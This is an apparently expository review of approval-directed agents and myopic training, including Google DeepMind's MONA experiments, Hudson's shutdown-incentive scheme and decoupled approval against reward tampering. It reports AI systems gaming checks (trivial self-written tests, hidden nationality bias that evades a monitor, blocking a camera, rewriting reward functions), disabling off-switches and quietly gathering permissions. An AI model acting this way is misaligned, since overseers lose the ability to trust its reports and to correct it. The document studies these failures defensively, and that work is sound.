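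A machine can't choose every operation by whether Hugh would approve of it. Working out whether he would approve of moving a number from one place in memory to another itself requires moving numbers, so at the lowest level the machine has to follow its program without checking for approval. Christiano points out that a goal-directed machine has the same limit.

He thinks rating only the result would probably be safe too. The internal goals would then concern a single action, so a mistake in them would be dangerous only if it did irreversible damage before the action was chosen. If the mistake just led to a bad action, V would give that action a low score. The one possible exception he mentions is extortion, in which someone uses threats to make a component of the system forget a crucial fact, but he doesn't take it very seriously.

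This reply describes how the parts should behave, but not how to make them behave that way. Engineers usually train a neural network by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affected the final score. Christiano regards this as a simple approximation to the functions Vᵢ. If the approximation is too crude, the designer is in effect rating only the result. Training might then favour a part with goals beyond the present action, as long as that part helped produce well-rated actions.

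Rating each step also takes far more ratings than people can give. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes estimates that the system would have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so it needs a learned stand-in for the overseer. He sees human pride as a partial precedent. For example, Alex is proud of his honesty because he admires someone who prizes it, so a dishonest plan feels wrong to him as soon as he thinks of it, even if nobody would ever find out. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a general intelligence can work with an imagined overseer inside it, though he doesn't yet have a method for building one into a machine.

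Gillen uses human psychology to show how an imagined overseer might fail. If the imagined overseer stays simple while the agent becomes more intelligent, the agent will easily win arguments against it. If the agent consults it only on matters where the overseer knows more, the agent will eventually stop consulting it. If the imagined overseer is very detailed, the agent will know the overseer's blind spots and can avoid only the actions the overseer would notice. Nobody has shown that an AI system fails in these ways, but Christiano's reply doesn't rule them out.

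### Would the machine learn the wrong idea of approval?

In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection that a predictor trained on many of a person's judgements might infer that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, but with a different definition of utility from theirs. It would then predict approval for the action that scores best on its own definition, and that action might kill the user.

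Christiano answers that this would be a comically bad prediction. The dispute is therefore about how easily a machine could notice that the prediction is bad, or at least doubtful. People may find this easy only because they are predicting other people. In *Corrigibility*, he argues that the task is easy in a more objective sense, because working out whether a plan misleads someone is simpler than inventing a misleading plan. He adds that smarter systems should predict people better, and that developers will see how well the predictions work long before the systems become dangerous.

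Yudkowsky illustrated his doubt with ten barrels that a person can look inside and a machine can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The machine predicts "red" for the tenth barrel too, but that one contains white balls. The mistake is obvious to the person, though the prediction was reasonable given the machine's evidence. The hidden colours stand for aspects of human values that past judgements don't reveal.

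The example shows that a sensible learner can miss an error that is obvious to people. It is less convincing when the error is killing the user, because nearly everything people have written about death is relevant to predicting whether the user would object. Any current chatbot can predict that its user would object to being taken apart for data. The barrels are a better model for questions on which people have never had to form a view, such as which changes to a human mind would amount to its death.

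Small errors might also add up. Yudkowsky imagines an important objection that a person would raise in only one round out of a hundred. A machine that always acts on its best guess would predict "no objection" in every round, so it would never take the objection into account. But if the person has an independent 1% chance of objecting in each round, the chance of at least one objection in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Christiano proposes training a predictor to flag any instruction with even a 1% chance of meeting a vigorous objection. He concedes that this could fail if something were searching for plans that get past the predictor.

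In a comment on the same Arbital essay, Ryan Carey objects mainly to that search. He grants that the crater may well protect a system whose actions resemble those people ordinarily take. But a system that looks for the highest score can end up choosing actions unlike anything people do, for which the predictor has no examples.

*Corrigibility* has a related gap, because Christiano's argument mostly covers situations like those in training. For unfamiliar situations, he relies on adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system fail and then train it on them.

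### Short-sighted training and far-sighted thinking

Myopic training reinforces each action only by its own immediate score. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, for every step the agent waits for it. Myopic training sets γ to 0. It is the natural way to train an approval-directed agent, and it seems to lead directly to the second premise, that later ratings don't count.

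Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training doesn't make an agent *think* short-sightedly. If Dana rates actions by how much they will help her bakery over the next five years, the assistant can best predict her ratings by planning five years ahead. It gets high scores by planning this way whether the reward arrives now or later.

He also showed that a designer can turn approval into an ordinary reward. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. The reward is then

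R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

Suppose γ is 0.9. Dana would rate asking about a contract 0.8 and signing it 0.5. The best next action would get 0.9 after asking and 0.2 after signing.

| Action | Approval | Reward now | Reward now plus discounted future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.01 | −0.01 + 0.81 = 0.8 |
| Sign | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5 |

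A far-sighted agent trained on these rewards asks, just as a short-sighted one trained on approval would. Ngo concluded that short-sightedness provides no protection by itself. It also makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer has to predict what each action will lead to instead of waiting to see.

Hudson makes the same point about shutdown. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent, disabling its off-switch subtracts 1, and its overseer is about to press the switch. Obeying then has a value of 0, and disabling the switch has a value of 9. If a designer uses these long-run values as immediate scores and sets the discount factor γ to 0, the agent still disables the switch, but now for the score rather than to finish the task.

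Hudson's solution is to let the agent ignore stop requests at no cost, score every action as if the agent had used that freedom, and add a small bonus (here 0.1) for not using it:

| Action | Long-run value | Hudson's score |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, ignore stop requests | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, obey stop requests | 0 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch, ignore stop requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, obey stop requests | 9 | 9.1 |

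With this method, the agent leaves the shutdown switch alone and stops when told to. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't value preventing changes for its own sake, and agents learned the resulting goals in two small grid worlds. The method doesn't discourage an agent from blocking a shutdown when doing so takes no effort or resources, so designers must make sure that disrupting the switch takes some. The method also leaves the rest of the original goal in place, so an agent that needed a fortune for its task would still try to make one.

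An overseer could rate actions similarly, by asking how good each one would be if she couldn't interrupt it and adding a small bonus for obedience. Either way, the protection comes from which actions score well. Short-sightedness only prevents the agent from giving up a good score now for better ones later.

### Do small errors stay small?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Ngo that myopic training needn't produce myopic thinking, but defended myopic training for a different reason. He argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe worthwhile, because most simple rewards favour gaining power. Slightly wrong approval probably wouldn't do this unless the overseer actually considered the catastrophe correct. He cited a boat in a racing game that circled repeatedly because this earned points. A person asked to approve each move wouldn't have approved of the circling.

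Ngo replied that if rewarding an agent for collecting berries teaches it to seek power, then an overseer who approves of whatever she expects to bring in more berries should teach it the same thing. Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove when she saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo pointed out that she could also give that attempt a negative reward. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about what human overseers can do. Shah thought that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards, and that an overseer could stay more capable than the agent she was training. Ngo thought that an overseer of a really competent agent would have to judge actions by their results, which would bring back the incentive to seek power.

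Another participant pointed out that the formula for converting approval into reward works for any scores, including random ones. An agent that follows random scores is maximizing some reward, but it isn't likely to seize power. The conversion therefore doesn't show that the approval was dangerous, which depends on how the overseer arrives at her ratings.

Alex Turner gave a reason for optimism. A takeover requires many steps, and an approval-directed agent takes each one only if it expects a high rating for it, so many separate judgements would have to go wrong. Ngo denied that these judgements are independent, because the overseer asks the same question about every action. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each. The probability that she approves all ten is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) if her errors are independent, but 10% if they all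 come from one mistaken belief.

Abram Demski suggested that "myopic training" is a useful label only if it refers to methods where small errors in the score don't cause huge errors in the outcome. Independent noise in an overseer's answers would be harmless, but a wrong conclusion about human values that affects many of her other judgements would be as dangerous as ordinary reinforcement learning. Real overseers make both kinds of error, and nobody in the debate offered a way to measure how much of each.

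### An ambitious overseer

The fourth premise covers only power that the agent takes *without permission*. If Dana wants to own every bakery in town, she would give high ratings to buying up leases and courting the mayor, and perhaps to running a spare copy of the assistant in case a rival got the first one shut down. The assistant would then pursue her ambitious plan even though it had no such goals of its own.

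Christiano doesn't regard this as a fault. In *Corrigibility*, he lists help with acquiring resources and keeping control of them among the things he wants from AI systems. Even a modest overseer will approve of some self-protection by the agent, since, as Turner noted, he wouldn't approve of actions that break it. Approval-direction therefore makes the machine about as ambitious as its overseer. If the overseer were a dictator, the design would protect him from his assistant, as it protects Dana from hers, but it wouldn't protect anyone else from him.

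### Which premises survive

An approval-directed agent satisfies the first premise by definition, but a network trained on approval may not be such an agent. It may have learned to predict ratings using goals that outlast the action. The second premise, that later ratings don't matter now, also requires that the action not affect its own rating. If "approval" means whatever rating someone later types in, an agent that seized the keyboard could give that action the highest rating. Christiano noticed that the belief "I will take over and reward myself for it" could then be self-fulfilling. Using a prediction of what Dana would think of a proposed action before it can affect her avoids this problem.

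The fifth premise is fairly safe if designers always give the agent the option of asking, although in an emergency Dana might rate asking very low. The fourth, about what overseers disapprove of, is convincing for blatant acts such as deleting Dana's note, but weaker when no single act is blatant. Over a year, the assistant might ask for access to Dana's calendar, then her email, her supplier accounts and her bank. It gives a good reason each time, and she rates each request 0.9. By December she can't run the bakery without it, and switching it off would cost her a month's income. She has approved every step, but nobody has asked her to rate them all together.

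## Experiments with short-sighted training and far-sighted approval

Dana's assistant may have gathered its permissions only because each one helped with that week's work. But ordinary training could also teach an assistant to ask for access in March because access leads to higher ratings in December. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to remove that incentive and tests it in three small experiments. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meaning that training is short-sighted but the overseer who rates each action considers its later effects.

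The researchers work at Google DeepMind. One of them, Rohin Shah, had defended myopic training against Ngo. They cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as an earlier version of the same aim.

### Hacks that need several steps

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In a single-step hack, one undesired action gets a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters its user. A multi-step hack is an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high total reward.

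Suppose the assistant writes a checklist every Monday that Dana will use on Friday to rate its work that week. On Monday she checks that each item makes sense, but she doesn't notice what is missing.

| Checklist | Monday's rating | Friday's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the assistant to write easy checklists, because Friday's rating counts towards Monday's choice. If only Monday's rating counts, neither the easy list nor the thorough one has an advantage, so the assistant will probably keep whatever habit it started with. But if Dana can see that a thorough list will be more useful and rates it 0.9, the assistant will learn to write thorough ones.

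Dana never has to discover that the easy list is a trick. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice bad behaviour, which doesn't work if nobody notices. Multi-step hacks are often harder to notice, since an early step can spoil the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations no human has seen before.

### The two objectives

Let r<sub>i</sub> be the reward at step i and γ the discount factor. The two kinds of training then aim at different sums:

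ordinary reinforcement learning: choose the action that maximizes r<sub>i</sub> + E[γr<sub>i+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>i+2</sub> + …]

MONA: choose the action that maximizes r<sup>I</sup><sub>i</sub> + r<sup>A</sup><sub>i</sub>

In the second line, r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and r<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The forecast can come from a person, a hand-written formula, another AI system or a research project, but it must not come from observing what the action led to.

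Ngo had pointed out that myopic training doesn't stop an agent from thinking ahead. MONA's designers want the agent to think ahead, but only in ways the overseer can understand. The agent gains nothing from a long plan whose benefits the overseer can't foresee, because she won't rate its early steps highly.

### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 3.1. Let a<sub>i</sub> be the current action, s<sub>i</sub> the state it leads to, and T the last step. When choosing a<sub>i</sub>:

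- an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state from s<sub>i</sub> to s<sub>T</sub> and every reward from r<sub>i</sub> to r<sub>T</sub>
- a MONA agent has an incentive to control s<sub>i</sub>, r<sup>I</sup><sub>i</sub> and r<sup>A</sup><sub>i</sub>, but no later state or reward

An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get a higher score by doing so. The proof of the theorem uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. An incentive to control X exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the action through X to a score that counts for that action. For the ordinary agent, a path leads from the action through every later state to every later reward, but later rewards don't count for the MONA agent, so no path through a later state reaches a score that counts.

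When writing the checklist on Monday, the ordinary bakery assistant has an incentive to control Friday's rating, but the MONA assistant doesn't. Both have an incentive to control Monday's rating, for instance by persuading Dana that a poor list is excellent. The theorem also assumes that no arrow runs from later events back to the current approval. If Dana waited until Friday to rate Monday's list, that arrow would exist, and the MONA assistant would have the same reason to write an easy list.

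Short-sighted training can still produce a good agent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent behaves optimally if the approval perfectly forecasts how well the best possible policy would do from the next state. If the approval instead accurately forecasts how well a certain expert would do from there, the agent gets at least as much reward as the expert on average. Suppose a chess player would go on to win 60% of her games after her usual move and 65% after another. A perfect imitator would play her usual move, but a MONA agent trained on forecasts of her results would play the other one.

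### Writing the tests for its own code

The first experiment resembles Dana's checklist. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short Python problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and then a program. The program's main score was the share of those tests it passed. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem.

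Gemini could already solve such problems, which would have left little for training to improve, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They trained it on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each kind of training ten times with different random seeds. Both kinds used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score also reinforced the tests written before it.

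After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking its reward heavily. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. It then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. A correct program would also have passed all ten tests, but the scoring took off 0.002 points per character, so the wrong program, "return A", scored 0.016 points more than "return sorted(A)", which is eight characters longer. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value.

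The MONA agent simply sorted the list. It earned less training reward than the ordinary agent, but its programs passed more of the high-quality tests the researchers had held back. Both agents tried easy tests while learning, but only ordinary training reinforced them. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the experiment started by telling a capable model to do badly, which is unusual and which the researchers believe affected learning in subtle ways.

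### Deciding on loans

In the second experiment, the same model summarized a fictional loan application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted the right answer 70% of the time. A monitor, also a Gemini model, penalized any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

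A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. Over five runs of each method, the MONA agent reached roughly that level and the ordinary agent exceeded it. The monitor gave both agents almost no penalty, less than 0.002 on a scale that went up to 1.

To find out what the decisions depended on, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and scored the agents against the same answers as before. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply because its decisions had come to depend on nationality despite the monitor. The MONA agent's score stayed about the same.

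To check whether this was really a multi-step hack, the researchers also had a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, make the decision from the agent's summaries. Early in training, the ordinary agent did little better than the frozen model, so its strategy needed hardly any coordination between the two steps. Later it did much better, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate them. MONA prevented both the early and the later strategy, because in each the reward for a summary came only with the decision.

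### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. The 4-by-4 board had two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step, up to a limit of 50 steps. The researchers wanted it to push in only one box. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when it detected a box falling in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push in both.

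Suppose the intended solution takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20. The designers' own scoring gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second:

| Strategy | Reward the agent receives | Score by the designers' intention |
|---|---|---|
| Push in one box | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 |
| Block the camera, push in both | 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 | 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20 |

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates for neural-network agents from the data that the DeepMind team had released:

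| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

A MONA agent might avoid a hack only because it never discovered the hack. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this habit and pushed in a single box, after about as many training steps as an agent needed to learn the task from scratch. The changed incentives must therefore explain part of why MONA agents avoid the hack.

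The approval ratings in this gridworld experiment came from a program that had already computed the best way to do the task as intended. The experiment therefore shows what good ratings can achieve, but not whether a real overseer could supply them.

### Noisy ratings and longer horizons

The researchers simulated a worse overseer by adding random errors to the ratings. They also varied the horizon, which is how many steps of later reward counted towards an action. A horizon of one step gives pure MONA, and a horizon as long as the episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

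As the horizon grew, agents first failed at the task, then did it as intended, and finally hacked it. With accurate approval ratings, a horizon of one step was enough for the intended behaviour. With noisy ratings, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even under heavy noise it performed strongly at some horizons without hacking. An agent with no ratings needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy ratings.

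The safe range also depended on the hack. In versions where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead without learning the hack. A designer usually won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so the researchers advise a cautious estimate. The added errors were random, so the experiment doesn't cover an overseer with a single mistaken belief.

### When results leak into the approval

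A forecast can be wrong, so it seems sensible to base approval on what would actually happen. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in their loan experiment. They had a frozen model read each summary and make a decision, then used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval instead of asking a model to rate the summary. The method is related to decoupled approval, in which the overseer rates an independently chosen action instead of the one the system took.

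The agent still learned only from immediate scores, but its decisions again came to depend on nationality. A summary now got a high rating if it led the frozen model to the right answer, and nationality always predicted the right answer. The trial run removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its own later self, but not with the frozen model. In terms of the theorem, a path now ran from the summary through a later decision to the current approval.

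Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at a rating | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself after this action | She rejects plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the AI system carries on | She rejects plans whose benefits she can't see |
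| She asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | It may foresee a high score without mentioning the trick behind it |
| She finishes the task herself in a simulation | The system can nudge her into completing a hack |
| The AI system finishes the task in a simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation pays off |
| The AI system finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

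They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. It allows the system more freedom than the first, because a person can often recognize a good plan that she couldn't have invented or carried out.

The list puts MONA at odds with RLHS, the hindsight method that stopped shop chatbots from exaggerating. Exaggeration is a single-step hack, but RLHS shows the rater a simulated result, which gives the system a reason to arrange results that look good in the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to base ratings on foresight and handle single-step hacks by other means, such as giving the overseer AI assistance. For an assistant that recommends televisions, hindsight may still be the better choice, because exaggeration is the more likely problem and the customer can easily check the result.

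### What short-sighted training leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. A system still benefits from flattering the person who rates its next message. In the coding task, the agent could have written a program that recognized each of its own tests and returned the expected output. The penalty for long programs discouraged this, not MONA. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge them and no single step can do unacceptable damage. A line in a spreadsheet might meet that standard, while a finished business plan might not. Farquhar and colleagues accept that very capable systems might need inconveniently short steps.

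MONA can also hurt performance, since a MONA agent almost by definition earns less of the measured reward than an agent trained to maximize the total. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 difficult or impossible to learn, because the move's benefits surprised human experts. In Go, missing such moves is purely a loss, since the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward only roughly measures what people want, a surprising strategy with a high score may be brilliant or a reward hack, and the overseer can't easily tell which.

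The method also does not guarantee safe behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. A short-sighted agent could stumble into a hack in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks.

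A model may also plan ahead for reasons unrelated to its latest training. If its developers have given it a stable character with long-term aims, it might pursue a hack that MONA never rewarded. The theorem covers only the incentives created by the training objective, so it can't rule this out.

A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, did not produce the hack the researchers expected. They thought ordinary training would teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored several ways of cooperating, including telling each other their spending limits, but eventually bid up to those limits under both kinds of training. The researchers suspect problems with the learning setup. The result leaves open how often ordinary training produces multi-step hacks in tasks not designed to reveal them.

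Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still find and fix most reward hacking, and advised them to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers didn't trust their monitor to catch them all. They warned that training a system against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

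### Follow-up work and current practice

Heath then tested an overseer that has to learn what to approve of. He trained two simple predictors on examples from the gridworld, one for the probability of intended behaviour and one for the probability of hacking, and used the difference as the approval. In his best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

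This agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most of his settings only once. As he acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back, so the result gives little reason to trust or distrust learned approval.

Some developers train agents in the opposite way. *T1* (2026) describes a command-line agent whose training carries the final reward back over the whole interaction without discounting. Before training starts, the developers remove tasks that an agent could game, which is their main defence against reward hacking. They also monitored session length, because a reward for passing tests can encourage the agent to prolong its work to pass a few more.

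*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, explains that spreading a single final reward evenly over dozens of actions credits or blames many that had no effect. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), adds that rewarding only the final result leaves the steps in between unconstrained, and lists MONA among the remedies. One popular answer is to train a model that scores each step. This can resemble MONA, but the ordinary agents in the coding and loan experiments also received scores for their first steps, and they still learned to hack because later rewards reinforced those steps too.

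Google DeepMind still presents MONA as a line of research. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) write in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* that MONA is meant to keep an AI system's long-term planning understandable to people. Shah and Farquhar (2026) call it an alternative to their usual strategy of strengthening the overseer in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. They describe monitoring systems built into Google's internal agents, but mention no such use of MONA.

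## Influencing the overseer and removing the incentive to do so

Under MONA, Dana's assistant gains nothing by making Friday's rating easier to earn, but it still gains by raising the rating of its current action. It could do this by altering the record of the rating, changing Dana herself, or describing the action in a way that sways her as she reads.

An AI system can alter the record of its overseer's approval without changing the overseer's opinion. If Dana types 0.4 into an app, her assistant might change the stored number to 0.9. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) imagine an AI system that runs a trading firm and finds subtle ways to inflate the output of the function that calculates its profit. The firm might believe its hard-to-value assets were worth $1 million when it could sell them for only $10. Language models have occasionally tampered with their own scores in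 experiments. According to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function in under 1% of cases, and retraining did not fully eliminate either the loophole or the behaviour. The review cautions that this kind of training is artificial.

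Changing the overseer usually takes longer. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that gets its user hooked on games, because someone who only wants to play is easy to predict and please. They cite research in which recommendation software changed how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes. But most large studies of political polarization found that such software had only mild effects, in both directions.

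A persuasive description can influence the overseer in a single step. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano warns that a system trained on ratings will look for actions such that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". Chatbots trained on user feedback have learned to exploit their users' judgement. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) calls this "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people.

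### Letting the present overseer judge

Wireheading is when an agent corrupts the source of its own reward. The classic case is a 1954 experiment in which rats that could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre forgot to eat and sleep. In 2018, Abram Demski distinguished an easy and a hard version of the problem for AI systems.

In the easy version, the evaluator is software. An agent that maximizes the software's future output does best by rewriting it. A designer can prevent this by making the agent use the current software to evaluate every plan. The plan "rewrite the software so that it always outputs a million" then gets a low score, because it achieves nothing that the current software scores highly.

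In the hard version, the evaluator is a person, and the agent can gain by deceiving or brainwashing her. Demski saw Christiano's approval-directed agent as the same remedy applied again, with the present person judging the plan. Suppose Dana's assistant is considering two plans:

| Plan | Dana's rating now | Dana's rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the accounts | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spend a month wearing down her standards | 0 | 1 |

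An agent that maximizes Dana's rating afterwards will wear down her standards. An agent that maximizes her rating now will balance the accounts.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the software version. If θ<sub>t</sub> stands for the settings of the reward function at step t, and s<sub>t</sub> for the state of the world, the two kinds of agent maximize different sums:

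ordinary agent: Σ R(s<sub>t</sub>; θ<sub>t</sub>)

agent that uses its present reward function: Σ R(s<sub>t</sub>; θ<sub>now</sub>)

One example is a gridworld in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead at first. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects it. The agent can also step on special squares that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1.

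| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and foresees that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and plans as if the function would never change | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

The rock collector has no incentive to corrupt its evaluator, but it protects a faulty one from correction. Everitt and colleagues point out that this protection can be useful if accidental changes are the greater danger. They assume that the reward function scores only the state of the world, not changes to itself. Dana can also score changes to herself. For example, if her assistant proposed hiding a critical article to keep her from changing her mind, she could rate that action 0. The scheme therefore works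 better with a person as judge, provided she recognizes what the action would do to her.

It also protects only Dana as she is when the assistant asks. If she approves a small change to her habits each week, she judges each change as someone already altered by the earlier ones, and nobody considers what she would have said a year ago.

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats ratings as evidence about a fixed set of wishes. Under their assumptions, this agent has no reason to distort the evidence, but it may still want more evidence and might forcefully interrogate its user to get it.

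Demski saw two difficulties in putting a person's judgement inside an agent. The agent has to stay competitive with systems that plan ahead freely, and its learned model of the person has to be trustworthy. Suppose the assistant learns from thousands of Dana's ratings. The theory "Dana approves of whatever the app records as a high rating" fits the data at least as well as any theory about her real opinions. More ratings can't refute it, because a rating that did would have to be recorded as both high and low. Demski suggested also asking people to judge made-up cases, including imaginary worlds in which nobody is recording ratings. People could judge the machine's theories directly only if they understood them.

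### A person who is proud of being honest

In March 2026, Byrnes gave an example in which human pride works like Demski's remedy. Alex is proud of his honesty and would love praise from an honest friend he admires. He could get it by tricking the friend into believing he is honest, and he may be certain it would work. But he imagines the friend's reaction while he is still considering the plan, and the imagined friend is appalled.

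Byrnes attributes Alex's pride to a hypothetical part of the brain's reward system that he calls "Approval Reward". It gives Alex an immediate burst of pleasure when he thinks of himself as honest, so he doesn't have to wait for anyone's praise. Byrnes accepts that Alex may go ahead with the trick if other motives are strong enough, and claims only that the imagined friend discourages it.

One commenter offered a simpler explanation, that Alex would just be planning for consequences, since the real friend would turn against Alex if the truth came out. Byrnes has a better example in people who live up to their self-image when they are confident that nobody will ever know, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it.

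The judge in someone's head may also be a historical figure or a cartoon character, who can't correct anything. Wei Dai asked in the comments what would happen if the imagined approval drifted away from what is good, since no feedback would bring it back. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AI systems. He was studying pride the way the Wright brothers studied soaring birds, to learn from the mechanism without copying it. He also said this kind of self-image grows out of a lifetime of approval from other people.

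That remark suggests a partial answer to Dai, because real people help shape the imagined judge. An AI system whose model of Dana drifts would similarly need new ratings from the real Dana. Collecting those ratings gives the system another chance to influence them, so its designers need a way to learn from her without rewarding the system for that influence.

### Rating an action the system did not take

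One way to remove the incentive is for Dana to rate each proposed action before the assistant carries it out. Even if the action would tamper with the app, she has already given her rating. Hudson uses the same timing in his work on corrigibility, giving the reward after the agent has selected an action but before it acts. However, the assistant must wait for Dana at every step.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, found a way to avoid the wait. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, the action *a*, and asks the overseer to rate the other, the query *k*. It learns only about *k*. If *a* tampers with the app while Dana is rating "rewrite the price list", the inflated rating makes the assistant more likely to rewrite price lists, not to tamper.

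In one version of the method, each step goes as follows:

1. In state s, draw an action a and a query k independently from the policy π.
2. Carry out a, which leads to a new state s′.
3. Receive the recorded rating d for k, which the new state may have corrupted.
4. Change the policy's weights w by the rule w ← w + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s).

Here α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to move the weights to make k more likely. A high rating therefore makes the system more likely to choose k in future. When k = a, this is ordinary training on approval.

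Some assumption about tampering is necessary. If tampering replaced every rating with the same number, no method could learn anything from the ratings. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds an amount c(s′) that depends on the state it leads to, but not on the query:

d = V(k) + c(s′)

V(k) is the overseer's true rating. The average update then splits into two parts:

E[(V(k) + c(s′)) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[V(k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

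The second part can be written as a product because s′ depends on a, which the system drew independently of k. The last factor is the sum of π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) over all k, which equals the gradient of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Tampering therefore adds nothing to the average update, which is the same as it would have been with honest ratings.

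The proof doesn't require the overseer to notice tampering, but it does require V(k) to be a good rating. It also concerns only the average update, so a single update can still go wrong. The method doesn't prevent accidental harmful influence either. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) explains that a system whose individual actions are rated can still change its user's later preferences, but training doesn't reward it for doing so.

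### When tampering favours itself

Suppose Dana would rate honest work 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to any rating the app records. Under ordinary training, honest work gets 1 and tampering gets 0 + 10 = 10, so the assistant learns to tamper.

Now suppose the ratings are decoupled and the assistant tampers at a given step with probability p. A query about work receives an average rating of 1 + 10p, because the rating averages 1 without tampering and is 10 higher if the assistant is tampering at the time. A query about tampering receives 10p on average, so the average rating for work is higher by 1 regardless of p.

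The result changes if the extra 10 reaches only queries about tampering. Work then always gets 1, while tampering still gets 10p:

| Probability of tampering (p) | Work, if all ratings rise | Work, if only ratings of tampering rise | Tampering, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
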